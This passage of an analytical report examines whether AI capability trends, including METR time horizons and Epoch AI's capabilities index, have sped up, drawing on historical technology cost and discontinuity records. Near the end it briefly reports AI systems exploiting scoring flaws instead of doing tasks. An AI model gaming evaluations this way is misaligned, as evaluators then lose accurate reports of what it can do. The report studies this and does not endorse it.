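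Chip makers also used Moore's law to plan their research, so it was partly a target they worked to meet. The cost of a chip factory doubled about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law. At that rate, the cost rises about a thousandfold in 40 years. The steady growth in transistor counts depended on companies being willing to pay these rising costs.

Progress on other measures of the same chips slowed sharply. Clock speed, the number of basic cycles a processor completes per second, rose from 740,000 on Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 to 3.8 billion in 2004, doubling about every 2.7 years. It did not double again over the next two decades. Each transistor's power use had stopped falling in proportion to its size, so faster chips would have overheated. Manufacturers instead used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, which did little for programs that could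 use only one.

The cost per transistor fell by about 39% a year in Farmer and Lafond's data. Many industry analysts say the decline slowed sharply in the early 2010s, though Intel disputed this for its own chips. Any slowdown is harder to date because manufacturers publish few cost figures. Someone who extended Moore's law in 2004 would have been roughly right about transistor counts but would have greatly overestimated clock speed. Similarly, AI benchmark scores could keep improving on trend without economic output keeping pace.

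### How often progress jumps

A cost record can also contain a sudden leap that no extrapolation would have predicted. The research group AI Impacts collected historical examples to judge how likely such a leap is in AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, measures each leap in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record improves by two units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the leap counts as 95 years.

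AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Fifteen had at least one sudden jump equal to more than 100 years of progress at the previous rate, but in some the earlier trend was too unclear for the jump to mean much. Counting only clear departures from a well-defined trend, AI Impacts found 14 jumps of that size in 12 trends, caused by 10 separate events.

The largest of these jumps came from nuclear weapons. Earlier explosives were all chemical and had improved slowly for centuries. The Hiroshima bomb weighed over four tonnes and released as much energy as about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. AI Impacts estimates that the jump in energy per unit of weight was equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though the cost data are weak.

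Whether the transatlantic telegraph broke a trend depends on the measure used. Messages had previously crossed the ocean by ship, and ships had become faster only gradually. The first cable, in 1858, sped up the sending of a short message by the equivalent of 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. It failed within weeks, and its replacement in 1866 counts as another jump of 1,335 years. But AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015 in a broader measure of telecommunications, the rate of data transmission multiplied by the distance covered.

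The number of jumps found also depends on the curve used for extrapolation. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven jumps, each equal to between 10 and 100 years of progress on the earlier trend, if that trend is treated as linear or exponential, and none if it is treated as hyperbolic.

These counts don't show how often jumps happen in technology generally, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. It offered between $50 and $500 for good examples, Discover reported. AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound. Patchy records also create false jumps, since an invention looks more sudden if nobody recorded the steps before it. But AI Impacts studied some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

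Taken at face value, the data show about one large, clear jump per trend every thousand years. That rate is of little use for forecasting AI timelines, because a year of progress is a much bigger change in a fast field. The time horizons that Kwa and colleagues estimated for GPT-2 and o3 imply a doubling about every six months. At that pace, even a ten-year jump would mean 20 doublings at once, enough to turn a one-hour horizon into one of more than a century. A one-year jump would be far too small for AI Impacts to count, but it would still bring a forecast date forward by a year.

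Lasting changes in pace matter more over a decade, and AI Impacts found several. The record temperature at which a material can carry electricity without resistance, known as superconducting, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of a new compound in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. After the invention of printing, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43.

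The two AI records in the collection contained no jump of more than ten years. One was the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. However, AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results to estimate a trend from.

### Whether the results carry over to AI

AI's time horizon, with a doubling time of six months, has grown faster than almost any technology in these samples has improved. The median technology in Farmer and Lafond's test became about 7% cheaper each year, which halves its cost in ten years. Only five of the 53 improved faster than 12% a year: transistors, computer memory, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Sequencing improved fastest, its cost halving about every ten months. The comparison with AI is loose because the length of a task and the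 cost of a product are different quantities.

Fast progress does not make dates easier to forecast. Farmer and Lafond found that the typical yearly shock was about 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, plus a small constant. A typical shock therefore put a fast technology about nine months ahead of or behind its trend, and a slower one somewhat further. If AI followed the same pattern, several such shocks could move a forecast date by years. But the relation is based on only a handful of fast technologies, and AI's pace is outside their range.

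Technologies that failed early are also missing from the data. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken cost and production figures, and a product that nobody could make cheaply enough to sell rarely leaves such a record. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is probably strongly biased because the series come from earlier published work. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they removed half their technologies at random, but that check cannot correct for technologies that never entered the database. Their successful hindcasts are therefore better evidence about how an established technology continues than about whether a new one will keep improving.

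The biggest difference from AI is that none of these technologies contributed much to its own improvement. Cheaper milk does not help anyone breed better cows, and solar panels do not help anyone design better panels. Computers are the closest precedent, because engineers have long used them to design new chips. Even so, the growth rate of transistor counts did not keep rising, perhaps because people continued to do most of the research and each advance was harder than the last. An AI system that could replace those researchers would change the process that produced the trend, and these records do not show what would happen after such a change.

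## Tests for a change of pace in AI capability data

AI capability data cover a much shorter period than those cost records. METR's time-horizon series, the longest in wide use, starts in 2019, and only 17 of the 33 models in its original version set a new record when they came out. Even so, several groups have tested such data for a change of pace. Most find one in 2024, but they disagree about whether growth is now steady, still speeding up or about to level off.

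### A doubling time that depends on the start date

Kwa and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the time horizon of the best AI systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) remeasured 14 of the models on a larger set of tasks, 228 instead of 170, and fitted the trend from three starting dates. The last column of the table extends each trend from the 320 minutes measured for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to a working month of 167 hours, which is about five doublings away.

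| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | One-month horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

If the growth rate had been constant, starting the record later would make the estimated doubling time less precise, but it would be about as likely to be too long as too short. Here, each later start gives a shorter doubling time on both sets of tasks, as one would expect if growth had sped up.

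Comparing periods that don't overlap shows the size of the change more clearly. From GPT-2 in February 2019 to the version of GPT-4 released in November 2023, the horizon grew from two seconds to 3.6 minutes, or 1.4 doublings a year. From then to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled 3.2 times a year. However, the choice of dividing date makes growth in the second period look faster. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 already had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, so a trend that starts in 2024 leaves out a flat stretch just before it.

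Chance could also explain part of the gap. In Farmer and Lafond's cost records, a typical yearly shock was about three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. If the time horizon follows a random walk with shocks of that relative size, a typical yearly shock is about 1.5 doublings, and the gap between the two periods is only about 1.4 standard errors. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, excludes 196 days, but METR calculated it by resampling tasks and test runs, so it doesn't account for chance variation in when developers made their advances.

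The choice of tasks also affects the estimated pace. The larger task set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, because it lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones. The measured horizon fell 57% for GPT-4's November version and rose 55% for GPT-5.

Models released later are a better test, because nobody could have fitted the trends to them. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, a doubling time of 196.5 days predicts a horizon of about 7 hours in early February 2026 and 8.5 hours in early April. A doubling time of 88.6 days predicts 9.5 and 15 hours for the same dates. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee had calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied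 somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year.

Both measurements fit the fast trend much better than the slow one, but they aren't conclusive. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from just under 3 hours to just over 12, and the slow trend would fit better from a higher starting point. The series also can't be used to test the trends much further, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

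### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most thorough comparison of possible trends. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
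|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + b·t | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Constant for each kind of model |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with one break if that fits well enough | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t·(b + c·ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises |
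| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the approaches that succeeded more likely.

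Epoch AI scored the curves on hindcasts, adding one observation at a time to the data it fitted. Before looking at the results, it chose the average error over the next six months as its main score. It also tried four ways of selecting the data, such as counting only record-setting models or only the main releases of three large developers, and checked whether dropping any single observation changed the ranking.

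Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. On those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started with a one-off gain in performance and then improved two to three times faster than the others. Several of the continuously accelerating curves gave forecasts that were nearly as good, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

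The winning statistical model benefits from hindsight. A forecaster in mid-2024 had no reasoning models to fit a line to and no reason to expect that a new kind of AI model would change the slope. The result is good evidence that the pace changed, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the change. Epoch AI also warns that the label "reasoning model" covers several developments that arrived within a few months of each other, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power used for each answer.

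Six months is also too short to separate a single change of pace from growth that keeps speeding up. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's task results, found that four curves fitted equally well: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. The 95% range for reaching a 125-year horizon was June 2031 to October 2033 with the straight line, and July 2028 to March 2032 with the quadratic. A commenter on the reanalysis replied that results going back to 2019 would probably rule out some of these shapes, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating curve would fit best. But that test would rely on a few early models that could do only very short tasks.

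On WeirdML, a single line gave the best forecasts. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a change.

The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have targeted them. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check. Forecasters of AI's effect on management or law should therefore not assume that the faster pace applies there.

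### Dating the break

In the earlier *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI searched the ECI for the date of the change, using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. It fitted two straight lines that had to meet at the break, tried 5,000 possible dates, and chose the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

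When Epoch AI resampled the data and repeated the search, 90% of the dates for the change of pace fell between March 2023 and August 2024, and the later pace was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one. The bent line also scored better than a straight line on AIC and BIC, two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. In resampled data, it scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC.

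These scores treat the break date as one ordinary parameter, but Epoch AI picked it from 5,000 candidates. The published AIC values imply that adding the break reduced the sum of squared residuals by about 42%, equivalent to a test statistic of roughly 9. Andrews's 5% threshold for a search over possible dates is also about 9. His threshold assumes data without a trend, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that the statistical evidence for this break is moderate. Korenblit reached a similar conclusion about METR's data. The best-fitting break was in early 2024, and the slope rose more than sevenfold after it, but a single line fitted almost as well.

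The estimated break came five months before the first reasoning models, possibly because the fit allowed a bend but not a jump. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models released since 2023. The reasoning line was nearly 5 points above the other on 12 September 2024. The two lines cross in February 2024 when extended backwards, so a fit that doesn't allow a jump would put the break around then even if the real change was a jump in September.

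Another explanation is that progress had already sped up without reasoning models. Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-4 had almost a year earlier. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI also counts as non-reasoning, scored 11 points more than Claude 3 Opus. The straight line for non-reasoning models, which rises by 6 points a year, therefore combines a flat year with a fast one. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points either way, so this contrast may be exaggerated, but it is still a reason to doubt that reasoning models caused the whole change.

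Since then, the pace has been steady. Epoch AI finds that the record rose by 14 points a year between September 2024 and June 2026. Measured from one record to another, it rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If growth were still speeding up as much as it did in 2024, the second figure should be clearly higher. These figures predate a change in how Epoch AI calculates the index, which its *Our latest work* dates to November 2026. They also describe only the best public models. According to Globaia, METR judged after a study inside Anthropic that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

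### How well an index can detect acceleration

The ECI is based on a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) for comparing models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If an old model and a newer one were both tested on an easy benchmark, and the newer one and the latest one were both tested on a hard benchmark, the newer model's scores make it possible to compare the other two, just as two chess players can be compared through an opponent they have both faced.

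They applied this idea to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used the same formula as the ECI but a different scale, on which the WinoGrande benchmark has a difficulty of zero.

On this scale, the best capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To make the units meaningful, they compared capability with METR's time horizons and found

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69·C − 4.58),

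where C is capability. This relation explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so it doubles roughly every four months. Extending the line to October 2028, Ho and colleagues forecast a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

They also tested the method with a hindcast, fitting a straight line to the data available in September 2024. The line slightly underestimated the following year's models. They deliberately chose the worst possible date, just before reasoning models spread, but the miss was small because the forecast covered only a year. Their later estimates put growth at 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after. Over five years, that difference would add up to 1.7 units, which their formula converts into a horizon about 500 times longer.

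Ho and colleagues then tested how quickly they could detect a doubling in the pace of progress. They simulated benchmark results in which progress suddenly sped up, fitted a line with one break, and counted an acceleration as detected when the second slope was sufficiently steeper than the first. With moderate noise, they detected a doubling within two to three months. Increasing the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

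The method also raised many false alarms. In artificial data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. That would raise a 20% probability of acceleration to about 40%.

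On the real data, the second slope was 1.95 times the first, just short of the twofold rise that Ho and colleagues required. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Their April 2024 break adds little to Epoch AI's estimate, because the two analyses share a method and much of their data. METR's tasks provide a more independent check, although many of the models are the same.

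### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a coming plateau about as well as continued growth. They fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to 15 record-setting models released up to November 2025:

time horizon = γ·σ(δ₁·date + δ₂),

where γ is the ceiling and the other two parameters set the curve's steepness and position. Such a curve rises fastest at its inflection point, halfway up, and slows after that. They estimated that the inflection had already happened, on 6 June 2025.

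This date depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured errors. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so the latest few models determine the curve almost entirely. A 10% error for GPT-5, which has a horizon of 138 minutes on the old tasks, adds about 190 to the sum of squared errors, while a tenfold error for GPT-2 adds 0.09. METR instead fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for any model.

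The resulting curve fits the early years very poorly. A logistic curve that matches o1-preview's 22 minutes in September 2024 and has its inflection near 100 minutes the following June puts GPT-2's horizon at well under a millisecond, whereas METR measured two seconds. Using squared errors in minutes also gives the most weight to the longest horizons, which METR measures least precisely in minutes. This is a problem even if, as one could argue, recent models matter most for detecting a slowdown.

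Ge and colleagues report an average squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because METR did not fit its curve to minimise that error. They also report an error of 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's curve, for a more flexible exponential model that includes METR's curve as a special case. They fitted this model to success rates on individual tasks, so its large error on raw minutes is weak evidence about whether growth is exponential.

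Later measurements have refuted the S-curve as a forecast. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection. In June 2025 the best measured horizon was between 94 minutes (o3) and 109 minutes (xAI's Grok 4), which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, although its interval included 200. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached more than three times the ceiling, and Claude Mythos Preview almost five times. METR had warned that fitting a logistic curve to growth that hasn't yet slowed is unreliable, because small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

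Their other model is harder to dismiss. It treats the time horizon as a product of two technologies:

time horizon = γ₁·base·(1 + γ₂·reasoning),

where "base" is what a model can do without reasoning and "reasoning" is zero for models without it. Each follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues estimated that base capability passed its inflection in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The model stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026 and then levels off.

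Since the measured horizons were already above that trend in early 2026, this model also forecast too little growth. Its plateau remains untested because METR can't reliably measure longer horizons. The inflection date for reasoning also fell after the data ended, so it has the weakness METR warned about. Ge and colleagues say the plateau is built into the model unless another breakthrough arrives, and that they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are.

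They also prove a theorem about what happens when several technologies multiply one another's effects. Suppose that there are k of them, each following the same S-curve but reaching its inflection a time α after the one before:

f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)·…·σ(x − kα),

where x is time and α is at least 2. Before any of them matures, all k grow exponentially and the product grows at rate k. Each one that levels off then stops contributing, so the growth rate falls roughly as k − x/α until it reaches zero. With three technologies, the doubling time becomes one and a half times as long after the first matures and three times as long after the second.

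On a logarithmic scale, the theorem therefore describes a gradual slowdown, whereas METR's series sped up. They differ because the theorem assumes that all the technologies are present from the start and equally powerful. If a new technology arrives later and improves faster than the old ones did, the product can speed up. Reasoning may have been such a technology, but neither METR's data nor the theorem shows how often new ones arrive or how powerful they are.

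### One model and two very different slopes

A recent break is easy to misjudge because its estimated size can depend heavily on where it is placed. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks, and its models had followed a fairly straight line until Claude Mythos Preview. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times the earlier rate. With the break one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times the earlier rate.

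Both slopes depend mostly on a single new model, Mythos Preview. Each implies a rise of about 11 points between the break and that model, over 134 days for the earlier break and 61 days for the later one. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, the slope after the later break would have been about half as steep.

The choice of benchmarks can also affect the result. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. But when outsiders converted the model's score to Epoch AI's scale, they got about 161, close to the 159.5 that Epoch AI's trend gives for early April. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and more tasks that require a model to act on its own.

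Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance or an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not repeat every few months. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, supports that view because it was back on the earlier trend on Anthropic's index. It may be a smaller model, so its result doesn't prove that the jump was a one-off, but a forecaster who had adopted the 4.28-fold slope would have had to abandon it within two weeks.

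### One trend, one break or a chain of technologies

A single steady trend since 2019 is the weakest of the three descriptions for programming and mathematics. It underestimated the models of early 2026, and a single line did worse than separate lines in Epoch AI's hindcasts. It remains possible if yearly shocks are large, and is still the best available description of WeirdML.

A single break during 2024, with a roughly constant pace on each side, fits the data better. It accounts for both the faster growth on three measures and the steady rise of the ECI since then. Several moderately strong results support it, but they share many of the same models, so the statistical support is weaker than the number of studies suggests. The date of the break is uncertain by more than a year.

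A chain of overlapping technologies can produce the same record, because one powerful new technology looks like one break. The two descriptions differ in what they predict next. If the gains from reasoning follow an S-curve, they should shrink, and progress should slow until another technology takes over from reasoning. The ECI showed no such slowdown up to June 2026, which counts against an early plateau. But a chain can also keep a steady pace if new methods keep arriving in time, as they did for computer chips.

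Choosing between them would require knowing how often breaks occur, and one break in about seven years is very little evidence. If breaks arrive at random at a constant average rate, a single break in seven years is compatible with rates from one every few centuries to about four every five years. The chance of another within five years could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 98%.

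## Whether the measures of AI progress are themselves stable

The tests for a change of pace all treat the measure as fixed. If the measure changes, the trend line can bend while progress stays steady, or stay straight while progress speeds up. For example, if the novelist's new word processor counts every hyphenated word as two, her daily count rises even though she writes no more.

### From a timed task to a time horizon

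METR bases the human time for a typical task on about four attempts. It takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, so successes after one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. The people attempting the task get the same instructions as the AI system and have no background in the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and someone who already knew the code would usually be faster.

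METR then runs each AI system six times on every task, and an automatic scorer marks each run as a success or a failure. In log-odds form, the logistic curve that METR fits to the results is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t,

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time in minutes, α reflects the system's ability and β is the drop in log-odds each time the task length doubles. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. With α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, that is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. At 80% the left side is 1.39, and the horizon is only 26 minutes.

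METR fits the curve to results on tasks of every length, so it can get this answer without a task of exactly 128 minutes. An error in the short tasks can therefore change the estimated horizon of a system that mostly fails on long ones.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human timing, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead. Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated runs provide less information than the same number of independent runs would. All of a system's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

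### Equal multiples are not equal gains

In METR's formula, every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the logarithm of human time with a spline, a smooth curve that could take almost any shape as long as longer tasks never became easier. In their fit, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller gain than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

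They tested the spline on results it had not been fitted to by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting each group's results from the other four. The spline models did better than the straight line on all 12 of their scores. Much of the improvement came from six AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference could have been due to chance.

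A flat stretch like this can make steady progress look like a burst. If ability rises by the same amount each year, the horizon grows steadily up to about 2 minutes, jumps to 30 minutes with little extra ability, and then returns to roughly its old pace. The best systems passed through this range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, the same period in which most studies place the change of pace.

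However, the flat stretch doesn't account for that change. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line method in effect measured ability across the whole task set, so a bend in its published series is still a bend in ability. Only the labels in minutes were misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in the chart.

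The relation between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for AI matters more for forecasts. METR's tasks in this set take people 30 hours at most, and nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond that. If it barely rises between day-long and month-long tasks, a small gain in ability would bring a one-month horizon. If it rises steeply, the horizon could stall while AI systems keep improving at the same rate. A forecaster who extends the trend to one month therefore assumes both that ability will keep growing steadily and that the relation between human time and difficulty will stay the same.

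### Errors in the human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a very small, biased sample of its own peers. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

The objection about timing applies much more to the level of the trend than to its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis included failed attempts, because a failed three-hour attempt is evidence that the task takes longer than three hours. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is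 1.2 doublings, or about five months if horizons double every four months.

An error that affects all tasks equally does not change the doubling time. But METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short relative to the times for easier tasks, and the true horizon would have grown faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

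In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Even if the full cut applied to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and none of it to the version of GPT-4 released in November 2023, growth between the two would fall only from 3.2 doublings a year to 3.0. The mistake was therefore too small to explain the faster pace since 2024.

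### Too few long tasks

METR needs many tasks that a system fails to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It has few such tasks for the latest models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites a report by the news site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are at least 16 hours long. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even its expanded task set as nearly saturated.

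The margins of error have become very wide as a result. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR's 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 8.5 to 55 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's slow trend since 2019 predicted about 7 hours for Opus 4.6, which is inside the interval, and 8.5 hours for Mythos Preview, which is at the interval's lower end. Lee therefore thinks nobody can tell from these results whether the recent acceleration is real.

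Cheating adds more uncertainty, because an AI system can sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In June 2026, METR obtained three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored such runs: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours. A horizon is lowest when cheating counts as failure and highest when it counts as success. The highest figure here is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of scoring rule shifts the model's position on the trend by at least a year and a half.

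Longer tasks would help, but calibrating them takes a lot of time. Timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work, even if everyone succeeded.

On 20 November 2026, METR published results on a revised set of tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but AI systems were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The systems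 also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single round of testing can't show whether their judgement is also improving more slowly.

### New versions of old benchmarks

Once a benchmark saturates, researchers switch to a harder one. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, scores on the two are not comparable, so researchers cannot simply join them into one long trend. They first have to test the same systems on both and work out how the scores correspond.

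When METR moved to its current task set, for example, it raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It also changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat, and switched to different software for running the tests.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven AI systems that METR had measured on both its old and new sets of tasks. A doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A forecaster who used old values for early models and new values for later ones would have seen growth appear to speed up by about a fifth at the switch. METR avoided this by remeasuring 14 models. But Costa's estimate is imprecise, and he calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference between the two versions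 would take about 31 systems measured on both.

Costa's other example shows that the choice of scale can also create a difference in apparent progress. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with different questions and answer options. Costa compared six systems with scores on both. In raw percentages, a 10-point gap on MMLU corresponded to a gap of about 13 points on MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, the gaps were almost equal, with a ratio of 0.98. An analyst using the same scores could therefore find faster progress after the switch to MMLU-Pro in raw percentages, but about the same progress in log-odds.

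Costa assembled these cases for a wider audit of the public record up to 12 August 2026. Of 71 quantitative results, 52 came from METR's current task set. Those 52 share tasks, scoring rules and methods, so they are not independent confirmations of a trend. Only seven of the 62 AI systems he examined had both a METR horizon and a published estimate of training compute. Public data are therefore a poor basis for testing whether the relation between training compute and time horizons has stayed constant. Costa selected the systems himself and calls them a sample, not a census, so another selection would give different shares. He concludes that a dated forecast depends on a particular version of a measure, not that forecasting is impossible.

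OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a measure that should not saturate in the same way. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen, and a lower value is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that the logarithm of perplexity on one internal set of texts fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and to below 0.8 for recent models. He argues that this measure stayed useful while older benchmarks saturated.

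A stable measure can still miss most of what changes. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi points out that perplexity reflects only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning or other later training. OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over the same period, the time horizon on METR's tasks rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because it depends on the texts used and on how a model divides them into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that even the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement.

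### Benchmarks compared with work inside AI companies

Apart from these problems, benchmark tasks may not resemble real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. He finds that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Horizons predicted from the ECI and METR's trend were 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

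A large gap is not surprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas real work often depends on earlier conversations and other people. METR had already found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

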